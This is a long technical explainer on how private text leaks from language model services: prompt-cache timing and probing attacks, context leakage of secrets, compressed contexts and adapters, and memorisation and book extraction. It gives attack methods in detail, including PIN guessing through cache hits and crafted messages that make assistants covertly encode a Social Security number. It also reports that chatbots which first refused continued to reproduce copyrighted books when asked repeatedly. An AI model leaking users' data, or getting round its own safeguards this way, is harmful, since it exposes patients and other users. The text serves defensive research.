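The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The audit describes the services as they were two years ago, and according to OpenAI's current guide, caches are not shared between organisations.

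Detecting a match of thousands of tokens is much easier than reading someone's prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. They also couldn't improve their accuracy by repeating a measurement, since sending a guess puts it in the cache and the next attempt may match the attacker's own earlier guess.

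### Reconstructing prompts in the laboratory

Researchers have extracted whole prompts from servers they ran themselves. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) was an early paper on timing leaks from shared caches. Gu and colleagues considered its extraction attack unrealistic because it ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token.

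In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) used response times to estimate how much of a prompt matched cached text, with 87% accuracy. Against a medical question-answering system with fixed instructions, they recovered the exact disease a user had entered in 62% of cases, but the exact description of symptoms in only 13.5%. There are far fewer diseases to guess from than ways to describe symptoms.

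Zheng and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store complete answers. The software embeds each new question and returns the stored answer to an earlier question if the two questions' embeddings are close enough, so an attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words. In tests on legal advice systems, the attack recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of questions, depending on the setup.

The PromptPeek attack avoids noisy timing measurements by using the order in which replies arrive. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) tests it on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those that share the most text with its cache, so a single extra matching token moves a request forward. The attacker uses a local language model to propose likely next tokens and sends these guesses among filler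 requests. The reply to a correct guess arrives among the filler replies, while replies to wrong guesses arrive last.

The table shows results for Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor. "Guesses" is the average number of guesses for a whole prompt, or for only the user's input when the attacker knew the template around it.

| Type of prompt | Fully recovered, no prior knowledge | Guesses | Fully recovered, template known | Guesses |
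|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks to fill in | 56 of 180 | 4,843 | 170 of 180 | 3,115 |
| Role descriptions followed by a request | 120 of 153 | 1,502 | 151 of 153 | 1,234 |
| Short instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 | 948 |

The 95% success rate that the paper reports for attacks without prior knowledge includes partial recoveries. For templates with blanks, the attack fully recovered fewer than a third of the prompts.

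In one example, an attacker who knew a template for calculating body mass index needed only 60 requests to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. That figure seems to exclude filler requests. The server handled up to 16 requests at once, and the attack needs more than 16 filler requests both before and after each batch of guesses, so sending 60 guesses one at a time would add at least 2,000 filler requests.

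The victim's text must also stay in memory throughout the attack. With more than 200 simulated users, the server began to discard prompts before the attacker had finished. A commercial service also spreads requests over many machines, so the attacker's guesses may not reach the one that holds the victim's cache.

### Guessing a block at a time

Luo and colleagues, whose own attacks read the cache directly, argue that such probing is hopeless against modern servers. vLLM reuses its 16-token blocks only if they match completely. An attacker who wants to see a match has to get all 16 right at once, and with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens there are

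100,000¹⁶ = 10⁸⁰

possible blocks. They cite PromptPeek as an example of an attack that this prevents. But PromptPeek ran on SGLang, where one token was enough, so their argument doesn't contradict its results.

The argument holds for text the attacker knows nothing about, but fails when most of the block is predictable. Suppose the clinic's assistant asks patients to confirm appointments with a standard sentence that includes a four-digit PIN. An attacker who knows the sentence only has to guess the PIN, so there are 10,000 possibilities instead of 10⁸⁰. If the tokenizer splits the PIN 4829 into "482" and "9" and a block ends between them, the attacker can guess the parts separately, which takes at most 1,000 + 10 guesses.

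Blocks still make some attacks much harder. In the body mass index example, suppose there are 2 plausible genders, 80 ages, 100 weights and 30 heights. An attacker who can test each field separately needs at most 2 + 80 + 100 + 30 = 212 guesses. If all four fields fall in the same block, the attacker has to search 2 × 80 × 100 × 30 = 480,000 combinations.

OpenAI's recent models restrict cache reuse more than matching by blocks does. Automatic caching saves everything up to the end of the latest user message, so a later request can reuse that entry only if it reproduces the whole message. Nobody could guess the patient's 300-token note, but an attacker could still guess a short message containing a PIN if their prompt began with the same instructions and earlier conversation.

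The attacker also has limited time. According to OpenAI's guide, requests beyond 15 per minute can spill over to other machines, which may not hold the victim's entry. At 15 requests per minute, an attacker could make 450 guesses during the entry's default 30-minute lifetime. Trying all 10,000 PINs would take about 11 hours, which fits within the 12-hour lifetime option. Trying 100 possible diagnoses would take under seven minutes.

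These estimates assume that one attempt per guess is enough. The cached-token count makes that realistic, but a patient sees the count only if the clinic's software passes it on. Without it, the attacker has to rely on a single noisy response time for each guess. The clinic might also notice 10,000 appointment confirmations from one account.

OpenAI's guide warns developers about "cache-hit probing across users", in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching content is already cached. All the clinic's patients reach OpenAI through the clinic's account, so the ban on sharing caches between organisations doesn't separate them from each other.

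The guide's performance advice can make this worse. It recommends putting shared instructions first and user details last, so that more requests can reuse the same entry. If the clinic instead began every prompt with the patient's name, the prompts would differ from the start, and one patient's probes would never match another's messages.

### Keeping users' caches apart

Developers can attach a cache key to each OpenAI request, and requests with different keys don't reuse each other's entries. The clinic could assign one key per patient. Its server has to choose the key, because an attacker who could set it could use the victim's key. The guide says only that separate keys help prevent probing, and it often describes them as separating "cache accounting". It doesn't guarantee that one patient's messages never affect another's response times.

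With separate keys, the system has to save the clinic's instructions once for every patient. On most recent models, saving text costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price and reusing it costs 0.1 times that price. If 100 patients each send a message before the saved text expires, a shared copy of the instructions costs 1.25 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.15 times the price of processing them once. Separate copies cost 100 × 1.25 = 125 times that price, or about 11 times as much as the shared copy. Later messages from the same patient get the discount either way.

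The clinic could avoid most of that cost with a setting that caches only the parts a developer marks. If the clinic marked only the end of its standard instructions, the system could reuse those instructions for all patients and would never save patients' notes for reuse. The clinic would pay full price to reprocess the conversation with each new message.

Intermediaries can undo a provider's separation of customers. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) asks whether OpenRouter, a gateway through which customers reach many providers, puts unrelated customers in one shared cache by sending their requests through its own accounts. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, summarises *KeyPooling*, a study that observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations. The researchers had deliberately pooled the customers in those configurations, so the result shows that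 the leak is possible but not how common it is in commercial gateways.

The simplest defence for a provider is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep many of the savings from caching, because different users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. Such overlap is more common in applications with shared instructions. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of requests reused text from another user. Gu and colleagues also suggest delaying replies that use the cache until they take as long as those that don't. Users would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing power. The delay wouldn't hide cache use if the bill still listed cached tokens.

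CacheSolidarity tries to keep most cache sharing between users. It records who created each cache entry, flags a prefix when another user reuses it suspiciously, and blocks further reuse of that prefix. In tests on vLLM, it achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower response times than full separation of users. These figures don't compare it with an unprotected cache.

Because the system reacts to reuse, a correct first guess still produces a cache hit. This hardly matters for a four-digit PIN, where a first guess is right once in 10,000 times, but it matters more if the patient's husband wants to check whether she sent one particular message. The system also turns on its protection only when response times distinguish hits from misses, so heavy server load would turn it off even if users could still read the cached-token count.

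Other designs choose what to share based on the text itself. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) finds sensitive passages using fixed rules, a general privacy detector and a check of the surrounding context, then keeps those passages private. *CachePrune* (2026) makes the choice for each token, so it can still share harmless text that follows a private name. With ordinary prefix sharing, a private name near the start of a prompt prevents reuse of everything after it.

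The protection covers only what the detector marks as sensitive. A detector would probably recognise the drug and the dose in the patient's note. It could miss her request not to tell her husband, which may be the sentence she most wants to keep private, because it contains no name, number or medical term.

### Secrets that affect ordinary replies

An attacker may also learn something about private text from the model's replies, even without a shared cache. This can happen whenever the text is in the model's context, whether the server supplied it as words, a key-value cache or compressed vectors. Encrypting the stored copy doesn't help, because the leak happens while the model is using the text.

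In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, and trained a separate program to predict the secret from the replies. To get training examples, they ran the same models with secrets they had chosen.

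For four-digit secrets, the program recovered the exact number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. With Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, it never did better than chance on secrets of four or more digits. The 82% is the best result for the most exposed model, using the type of request the researchers had picked as the most revealing, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

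Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression. A model that has to protect 4829 avoids writing 4829, even in a list where it could appear by chance. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − *P*(secret) / *P*<sub>uniform</sub>

where *P*(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and *P*<sub>uniform</sub> is how often it would appear if the model chose at random. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret. A random four-digit number would appear only once in 10,000 anyway, so its absence from a few lists means little by itself. The program presumably relies on broader shifts, such as which first digits the model favours. Leading digits were the easiest to recover.

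Models that suppressed more also leaked more, although this pattern came mainly from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Stronger instructions made Claude Opus 4.6 leak more. The program did no better than chance on each digit when one short sentence told the model to protect the number, but it got 64% of the digits right when the model was given a long, emphatic policy. A developer who responds to a leak by adding sterner warnings may therefore make it worse.

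The method works only if the attacker knows which model is in use and how long the secret is, and if the instructions single out the value to protect. The patient's note has no fixed length or format, so these results don't show that anyone could recover its text.

A second experiment is closer to her situation. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about a fictional user, including health conditions and financial events, and asked it to do routine tasks. They trained a program to detect from the replies whether a given fact had been in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were there but also reported 32% of those that weren't. A judge that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8%, with 2% false alarms. When the researchers adjusted the program to the same false alarm rate, it detected 14%. One reply would therefore give an attacker weak evidence about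 a patient's condition. The experiment covered only one user profile.

An attacker who can send the assistant specially written messages can also get the model to encode private data in its replies. In tests with a personal assistant whose files contained a Social Security number, Claude Opus 4.6 encoded the entire number in 52 of 70 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 29 of 70. Claude also wrote the number out openly in 69 trials, which a simple filter could have caught, while Gemini never wrote it openly.

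### Observing the hardware

An attacker can sometimes infer what a model is processing by running a program on the same machine and measuring delays in that program's own memory access. *SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that use sparse attention, which saves time by reading only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to each token, so the parts read depend on the text. The attack identified attributes of a user's question, such as the type of illness, with 90.9% success on average, and reconstructed replies with 87.3%. It requires that the attacker can run an ordinary program on the same graphics processor, that no partition separates the two users, and that the service uses fixed instructions the attacker knows.

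Running a model on one's own computer keeps the text away from the provider but not from other software on that computer. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reconstructed the meaning of a local model's replies by observing the processor while it converted tokens back into text. Their attack needs no administrator rights, so an ordinary desktop application or an editor plug-in could run it. However, the attacking program must run on the same physical processor core as the model's software, and it must be able to send the model prompts to learn which memory patterns go with which words.

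## Documents compressed into learned vectors and adapters

A key-value cache is a by-product of running a model, but developers create compressed contexts and document adapters on purpose, so that a model can use a long text, such as the patient's 20,000-token file, without processing it again. The compressed copy is useful only if a model can recover the file's contents from it.

### What each method stores

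To make gist tokens, developers add a few special tokens after a prompt and fine-tune the model with a mask that stops later tokens from attending to the prompt. Information from the prompt can then reach later tokens only through the gist tokens. The server keeps the gist tokens' keys and values and discards those of the prompt.

ICAE (in-context autoencoder) adds an adapter to a model and uses it to turn a text into a row of vectors called memory slots. The original model, without the adapter, then reads the slots in place of the text. 500xCompressor works similarly but stores the compressed tokens' keys and values at every layer. In Llama 3 8B, this gives each compressed token 16 times as many numbers as a memory slot.

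In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) compress a document without an encoder. They directly adjust the numbers in a small key-value cache until the unchanged model responds as if the whole document were in its context. One of the paper's examples of a suitable document is a patient's medical record. With Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary cache of the 20,000-token file would take up 2.6 gigabytes, while a Cartridge at the paper's main compression ratio would take up about 68 megabytes.

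Other systems store a document as an adapter. Parametric RAG trains one adapter per document and loads it when a search finds that document. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) points out that this takes a lot of storage. Newer systems avoid a separate training run for each document by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and outputs the adapter, as in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026).

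*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan et al., 2026) uses a hypernetwork to generate adapters from documents for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as in any earlier system of this kind. The hypernetwork splits each document into chunks and adds a block to the adapter for each chunk, so a longer document gets a larger adapter.

The table shows what each method's training rewards. The compression ratios for the first three methods come from Kuratov and colleagues' review of earlier work. These ratios measure different things, so they are only a rough guide.

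| Method | Stored copy | Training goal | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | Keys and values of a few special tokens | Same responses as with the full prompt | Up to 26 times |
| ICAE | Memory slots | Reproducing and continuing the text, then language tasks | 4 times |
| 500xCompressor | Keys and values of compressed tokens | Reproducing the text, then tasks such as answering questions | Up to 480 times, with much lower quality |
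| Cartridge, simple version | Trained key-value cache | Reproducing the document | 107 times |
| Cartridge, self-study version | Trained key-value cache | Same answers as with the full document | 38.6 times |
| Parametric RAG | One trained adapter per document | Learning rewritten versions of the document, with questions and answers | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Generated adapter | Same answers as with the full document | – |
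| Internalizer | Generated adapter | Reproducing the document | – |

None of these methods is known to be in commercial use. Devine and colleagues, who work at a company called Interval, say they aim to apply their method to real-world tasks.

### When the decoder comes with the system

A thief who steals search embeddings has to build a tool, such as Vec2Text, to turn them back into text. With ICAE, 500xCompressor or the Internalizer, the thief can skip this step because the stored copy is already trained to make a particular model write out the text. Anyone who has both the copy and that model can load the copy into the model and ask for the text. ICAE's decoder is the unmodified original model, so a thief may be able to download it.

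The Internalizer's results give some idea of how well this would work. Devine and colleagues generated adapters from unfamiliar documents of up to 4,096 tokens, then had the model predict each token of the document given the correct preceding text (teacher forcing). The model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it, so the adapter removed about 59% of the errors.

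A thief wouldn't have the correct preceding text and would have to build on the model's own output, including its mistakes. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 20 tokens in a row right would be 0.849²⁰, or about 4%. But the correct token was among the model's five most likely choices 97.8% of the time, so the thief would usually have a short list to choose from. A thief who already knew the fixed wording of a form would also have much of the correct preceding text, which is close to the conditions of the test. Devine and colleagues focused the training on tokens that are hard to predict, such as names and numbers (the drug and the dose in the patient's note), because later tasks depend on them.

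### Methods trained only to answer questions

Training a copy to reproduce a text can make it worse at everything else. The simple version of a Cartridge memorised its document perfectly, but the model then struggled with any request other than reciting it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model quiz itself about the document and trained the Cartridge on the resulting conversations, a method they call self-study. If *C* is the document, *Z* the Cartridge and *q* a question, the goal is

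*P*(answer | *Z*, *q*) ≈ *P*(answer | *C*, *q*)

*Doc-to-LoRA* uses the same kind of goal. This training doesn't directly reward keeping the wording, so the stored copy may keep only the facts. However, "repeat the document" is also a possible *q*, and a Cartridge that met the goal for every request would recite the text as well as a model with the document in its context. How much wording survives therefore depends partly on which requests the training conversations include. A thief with access to the compressor could also compress public texts and train a separate decoder on the results, as Zhao and colleagues did for single hidden states.

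Losing the wording does little to protect the facts. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of ways to compress a model's memory, give a lower limit on how often a system must answer wrongly. In simplified notation, it is

*P*<sub>error</sub> ≥ (*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, *H* is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and *B* is the number of bits the store holds about it. For the clinic's 100 diagnoses, *H* ≈ 6.64 if all are equally likely. If the assistant names the right diagnosis 95% of the time, the store must hold at least 6.64 − 1 − 0.05 × 6.64 ≈ 5.3 bits about it. A copy that can answer the doctor's questions about the patient must contain the answers. A thief with the copy and the model can ask the same questions, using software that wouldn't enforce the clinic's access rules.

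Compression loses some details. Most methods compress a document before anyone has asked a question about it, and Colaco and Lahjouji find that they often discard details needed to answer a later question. If the clinic compressed the patient's 20,000-token file into 100 vectors, each vector would stand for 200 tokens, about twenty times as many as ordinary compressors can store in one vector without loss. A thief would be unlikely to recover her note word for word. But the clinic wouldn't control which details were lost, and it would want to keep the drug and the dose.

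Any copy of the model that gist tokens were made for can use them without a secret key. Developers still sometimes describe compressed copies like these as encrypted. For example, *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026), which proposes a compression method, suggests that gist tokens can "function as encrypted memory" that humans can't read.

### How much text fits in one vector

Two studies from 2025 tested how much text a model can reproduce from a single vector. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) added one token to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only that token's embedding, for up to 3,000 rounds, to make the model write out a chosen text exactly. The table shows how many of 20 texts each model reproduced without a mistake.

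| Model | Numbers in the vector | Blog passages, about 23 tokens | Blog passages, about 213 tokens | Spanish web pages, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the largest model, storing a 1,000-character blog passage took about two minutes on one graphics processor, and the patient's note is only slightly longer. But Sastre and Rosá could only get the model to repeat the stored text, and they expect that answering questions from the vector would require further training.

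Kuratov and colleagues stored up to 1,568 tokens in one vector with Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a looser standard. They tested 50 texts of each length and required the model to predict 99% of the tokens correctly with teacher forcing, so a text of 1,568 tokens could contain about 15 errors. The vector accounted for roughly 1,100 of the correct tokens, and the model could predict the others without it.

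The limit was the same for novels that the model may have seen in training and for fan fiction published after its release, so the result doesn't depend on the model already knowing the text. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B stored 7,168 tokens.

These results show only how much text a vector can hold. The researchers optimised every vector for reconstruction, and none of the experiments attacked a deployed store. 500xCompressor instead converts a text in a single pass. When it compressed texts of similar length to those in *Memory Tokens* into one token, its reconstructions scored only about 0.6 out of 1 for word overlap, according to Sastre and Rosá.

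### Attacks on compressed copies

No one appears to have published an attack on a deployed store of gist tokens, memory slots, Cartridges or document adapters. A thief may not need a special attack on copies trained to reproduce their text, because running the decoder as intended returns some or all of that text.

The closest work, *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), examines messages in transit. In the systems it covers, a user's device runs a model's first layers, compresses the result with a learned compressor and sends it to a server. An attacker who knew both the layers and the compressor searched for an input that would produce the observed message. In tests on GPT-2, this recovered between 19% and 69% of the tokens on average, depending on the setup. A learned compressor doesn't prevent inversion by someone who has a copy of it, at least on this small, old model.

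Research on adapters has addressed different threats. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers data used to train an adapter, but the attacker must tamper with both the model and the adapter before the victim trains the adapter. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigates whether someone with only a finished adapter can tell what kind of data it was trained on. Even if this worked perfectly, it would reveal only that the clinic's adapter was trained on medical records, which is already known, and would not recover any patient's text.

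A thief with an adapter made from one patient's file could learn more by testing candidate diagnoses. The thief could give the model all 100 versions of the line that states the patient's diagnosis, with and without the adapter, and see which version's probability the adapter raises most. How often this would identify the right diagnosis is unknown.

### Compacted conversations

Providers already sell compaction, a kind of deliberate condensing that shortens long conversations. The customer keeps the shortened version and sends it back with the next request.

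Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a system that writes a summary of the conversation, by default when it reaches 150,000 tokens. The model's standard instruction is to write down "anything that would be helpful". The clinic receives this summary as ordinary text, so the summary needs the same protection as the log.

OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI also calls the content a "summary" in its guide, which suggests but doesn't confirm that it is written text. xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a similar item that is "only meaningful when sent back to xAI's API". In its example, a 12,000-token conversation becomes an item generated with 800 tokens.

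Little is public about how this encryption works, but the provider can decrypt the items, as it can with encrypted caches. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who make software for routing requests to AI services, report that OpenAI ties its encrypted items to the organisation whose account created them. They observed this through an error with items that hold a model's reasoning. A user of OpenAI's coding tool reported the same error after switching accounts, in a forum post titled *Codex App*.

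If compaction items have the same restriction, a thief couldn't use a stolen one from their own account. But a thief who also had the clinic's access key could send the item to OpenAI and ask the model to repeat the earlier conversation. This would resemble the injection attack on key-value caches, except that OpenAI's server would do the decryption.

The encryption may also cover less than developers expect. OpenAI warns that the compacted result can include other items from the conversation. According to earlier documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept all user messages word for word and encrypted only the rest, including the assistant's replies. If that is still true, the patient's note would remain readable next to the encrypted item. A developer who assumed the whole result was encrypted might store it somewhere with weak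 protection.

OpenAI keeps no data from automatic compaction if the customer turns off response storage. Storage is on by default, and OpenAI then keeps responses for at least 30 days. The clinic's own copy lasts until the clinic deletes it. Because the clinic can't read the encrypted items from OpenAI or xAI, it can't check whether one mentions a particular patient or remove only her details. To be sure her details are gone, it has to delete the whole item.

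## Training data held in model weights

An adapter generated from one document contains only that document. Ordinary training mixes many texts in the same weights, but someone who has a copy of the model, or can only send it requests, may still be able to recover parts of the patient's note.

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to limit the data that machine learning uses, distinguish several attacks open to a person who has only the trained model:

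- membership inference, which shows whether a particular record was in the training data
- attribute inference, which reveals part of a record, such as a known patient's diagnosis
- data extraction, which recovers whole training texts

Membership inference can do harm by itself. If the clinic trained a model only on records of people with panic disorder, anyone who learned that the patient's note was in the training data would know her diagnosis.

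### Telling memorisation from generalisation

A model has memorised a record if its weights contain information specific to that record. It generalises when it produces the right text from patterns that many records share. For example, if a model adds "food" after "Take the tablets with", the sentence may well be in a patient's letter in the training data, but the model would have produced the same word without that letter.

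Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, whose first author also led the work on Vec2Text, measure the difference in bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to write the text down with the model's help. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. In simplified form,

memorisation of *x* ≈ log₂(*P*<sub>trained</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*))

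and the result counts as zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well. Suppose the reference model gives the patient's drug a probability of 1/64 after the preceding words of her note, while the clinic's model gives it 1/2. The clinic's model has then memorised log₂(32) = 5 bits about the drug.

Most studies measure extraction. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely the exact continuation is by multiplying the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the product would be only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. The paper counts a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.1%, so the model would write the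 passage at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

Tests that try to extract training data from a model can miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed small differences in wording and found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, could reproduce 2.57% of a set of Wikipedia passages, compared with 1.42% when the wording had to match exactly. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that a text is absent from the weights, since another prompt might have worked.

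Other tests find memorisation where there is none. A chatbot can repeat a text that was not in its training data if the prompt contains that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data, and criticises earlier studies for claiming extraction from passages so short that the model could have predicted them without memorising them.

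### Repetition, model size and context

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Whether a model will reproduce a passage depends partly on how often the passage appears in the training data, how large the model is, and how much of the preceding text an attacker can supply.

Models from different companies tend to memorise the same passages because those passages are repeated in their training data. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study had all memorised two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that contain famous quotations copied on many websites.

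In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested how model size affects the extraction of passages that appear only once in a public training collection. They gave each model 50 tokens from a passage, generated 20 continuations and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This recovered the next 50 tokens exactly in 20% of cases for a model with 125 million weights, 51% for one with 1.3 billion, and 71% for one with 6 billion. The results show that a model can memorise a passage from a single copy, but the benchmark's creators chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, so the rates for ordinary text would be lower.

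Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of preceding text, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. An attacker who already has most of a patient's file is therefore much better placed to extract the rest than a stranger who knows only her name.

### How much a model can hold

To find out how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues had to remove generalisation from the measurement. They trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained

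64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits

After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it took to write down each string with the model's help. If a 704-bit string now took 204 bits, the model had stored the other 500. They added up the stored bits across all the strings, then repeated the experiment with larger sets. Models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total stopped growing. The researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity.

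The models' capacity to store training data rose almost in proportion to their number of weights (parameters), at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra 16 bits held no training data.

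These models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Applying the result to Llama 3.1 8B means extrapolating by a factor of 400:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Llama's training data contained about 15 trillion tokens, so the model can store an average of only 0.0019 bits per token. For a text as long as the patient's note, that is about 0.6 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. Taken alone, this average suggests that her note would be safe.

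But a model uses more of its capacity for some texts than for others. Her note takes up at most 5,100 bits, so the same 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 5 million notes of that size word for word. If a model stored it in full and nothing from nearly 9,000 others of the same length, the average would still be 0.6 bits per note.

The figure of 3.6 also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure with random labels instead of random strings and got about 0.78 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would have room for over a million notes, so the exact value matters little to the patient.

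Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. When the training set was large enough, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages outside it, so all the apparent extraction was due to generalisation. Membership inference was easier than extraction at every size. In some cases it scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, while extraction failed completely.

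The researchers used these results to derive a formula for how well membership inference should work, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. It predicts that a simple test will do no better than chance on a model trained on more than about 100 tokens per weight. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. However, the prediction is for an average passage in a collection without duplicates, and there are exceptions, including some whole books.

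### Books in open models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. On average, about 0.6% of random passages from the collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

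The table shows what percentage of a book lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
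| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All three models had both books in their training data. Most models memorised little or no text from *Sandman Slim*, and the same was true of most of the 200 books.

These tests supply 50 tokens of the real book each time, so an attacker would already need to have the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from just its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", by feeding the model its own output after that. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading when it did. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

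The same test was also run on books published after the models' training, to check whether the model could have produced such passages by chance. For one 2025 novel, no passage had a probability above 1 in 10¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

### Books in commercial products

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing protected text, and their users cannot see the model's probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly exactly.

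Two of the products complied straight away. The other two refused at first, but this did not prevent extraction. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
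| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each product, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights contain. They tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. However, they recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, and none of the products could continue it.

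The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025. When they checked again three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the products.

Popular books are a poor guide to the risk for one private note, because a famous novel appears in the training data many times, in quotations, reviews and pirated copies. A note pasted once into a consumer chatbot is more like *Sandman Slim*, or even less exposed. Still, these experiments show that a model's size and general training don't prevent it from retaining exact text, and that a refusal to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

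### Fine-tuning on private records

Private text is more likely to leak when an organisation trains an existing model on its own small collection of documents. Training usually goes through such a collection several times, so the model processes each record repeatedly even if the collection contains it only once. The model's users may also know how the organisation's documents are worded, which gives them the context they need to get the model to reproduce a record.

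Al Sahili and colleagues tested this with Enron emails. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 more that contained a phone number, then gave each model the text before a number and asked for the rest. The table shows how often the model wrote the exact number, by how many times the email appeared in the training set.

| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
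|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
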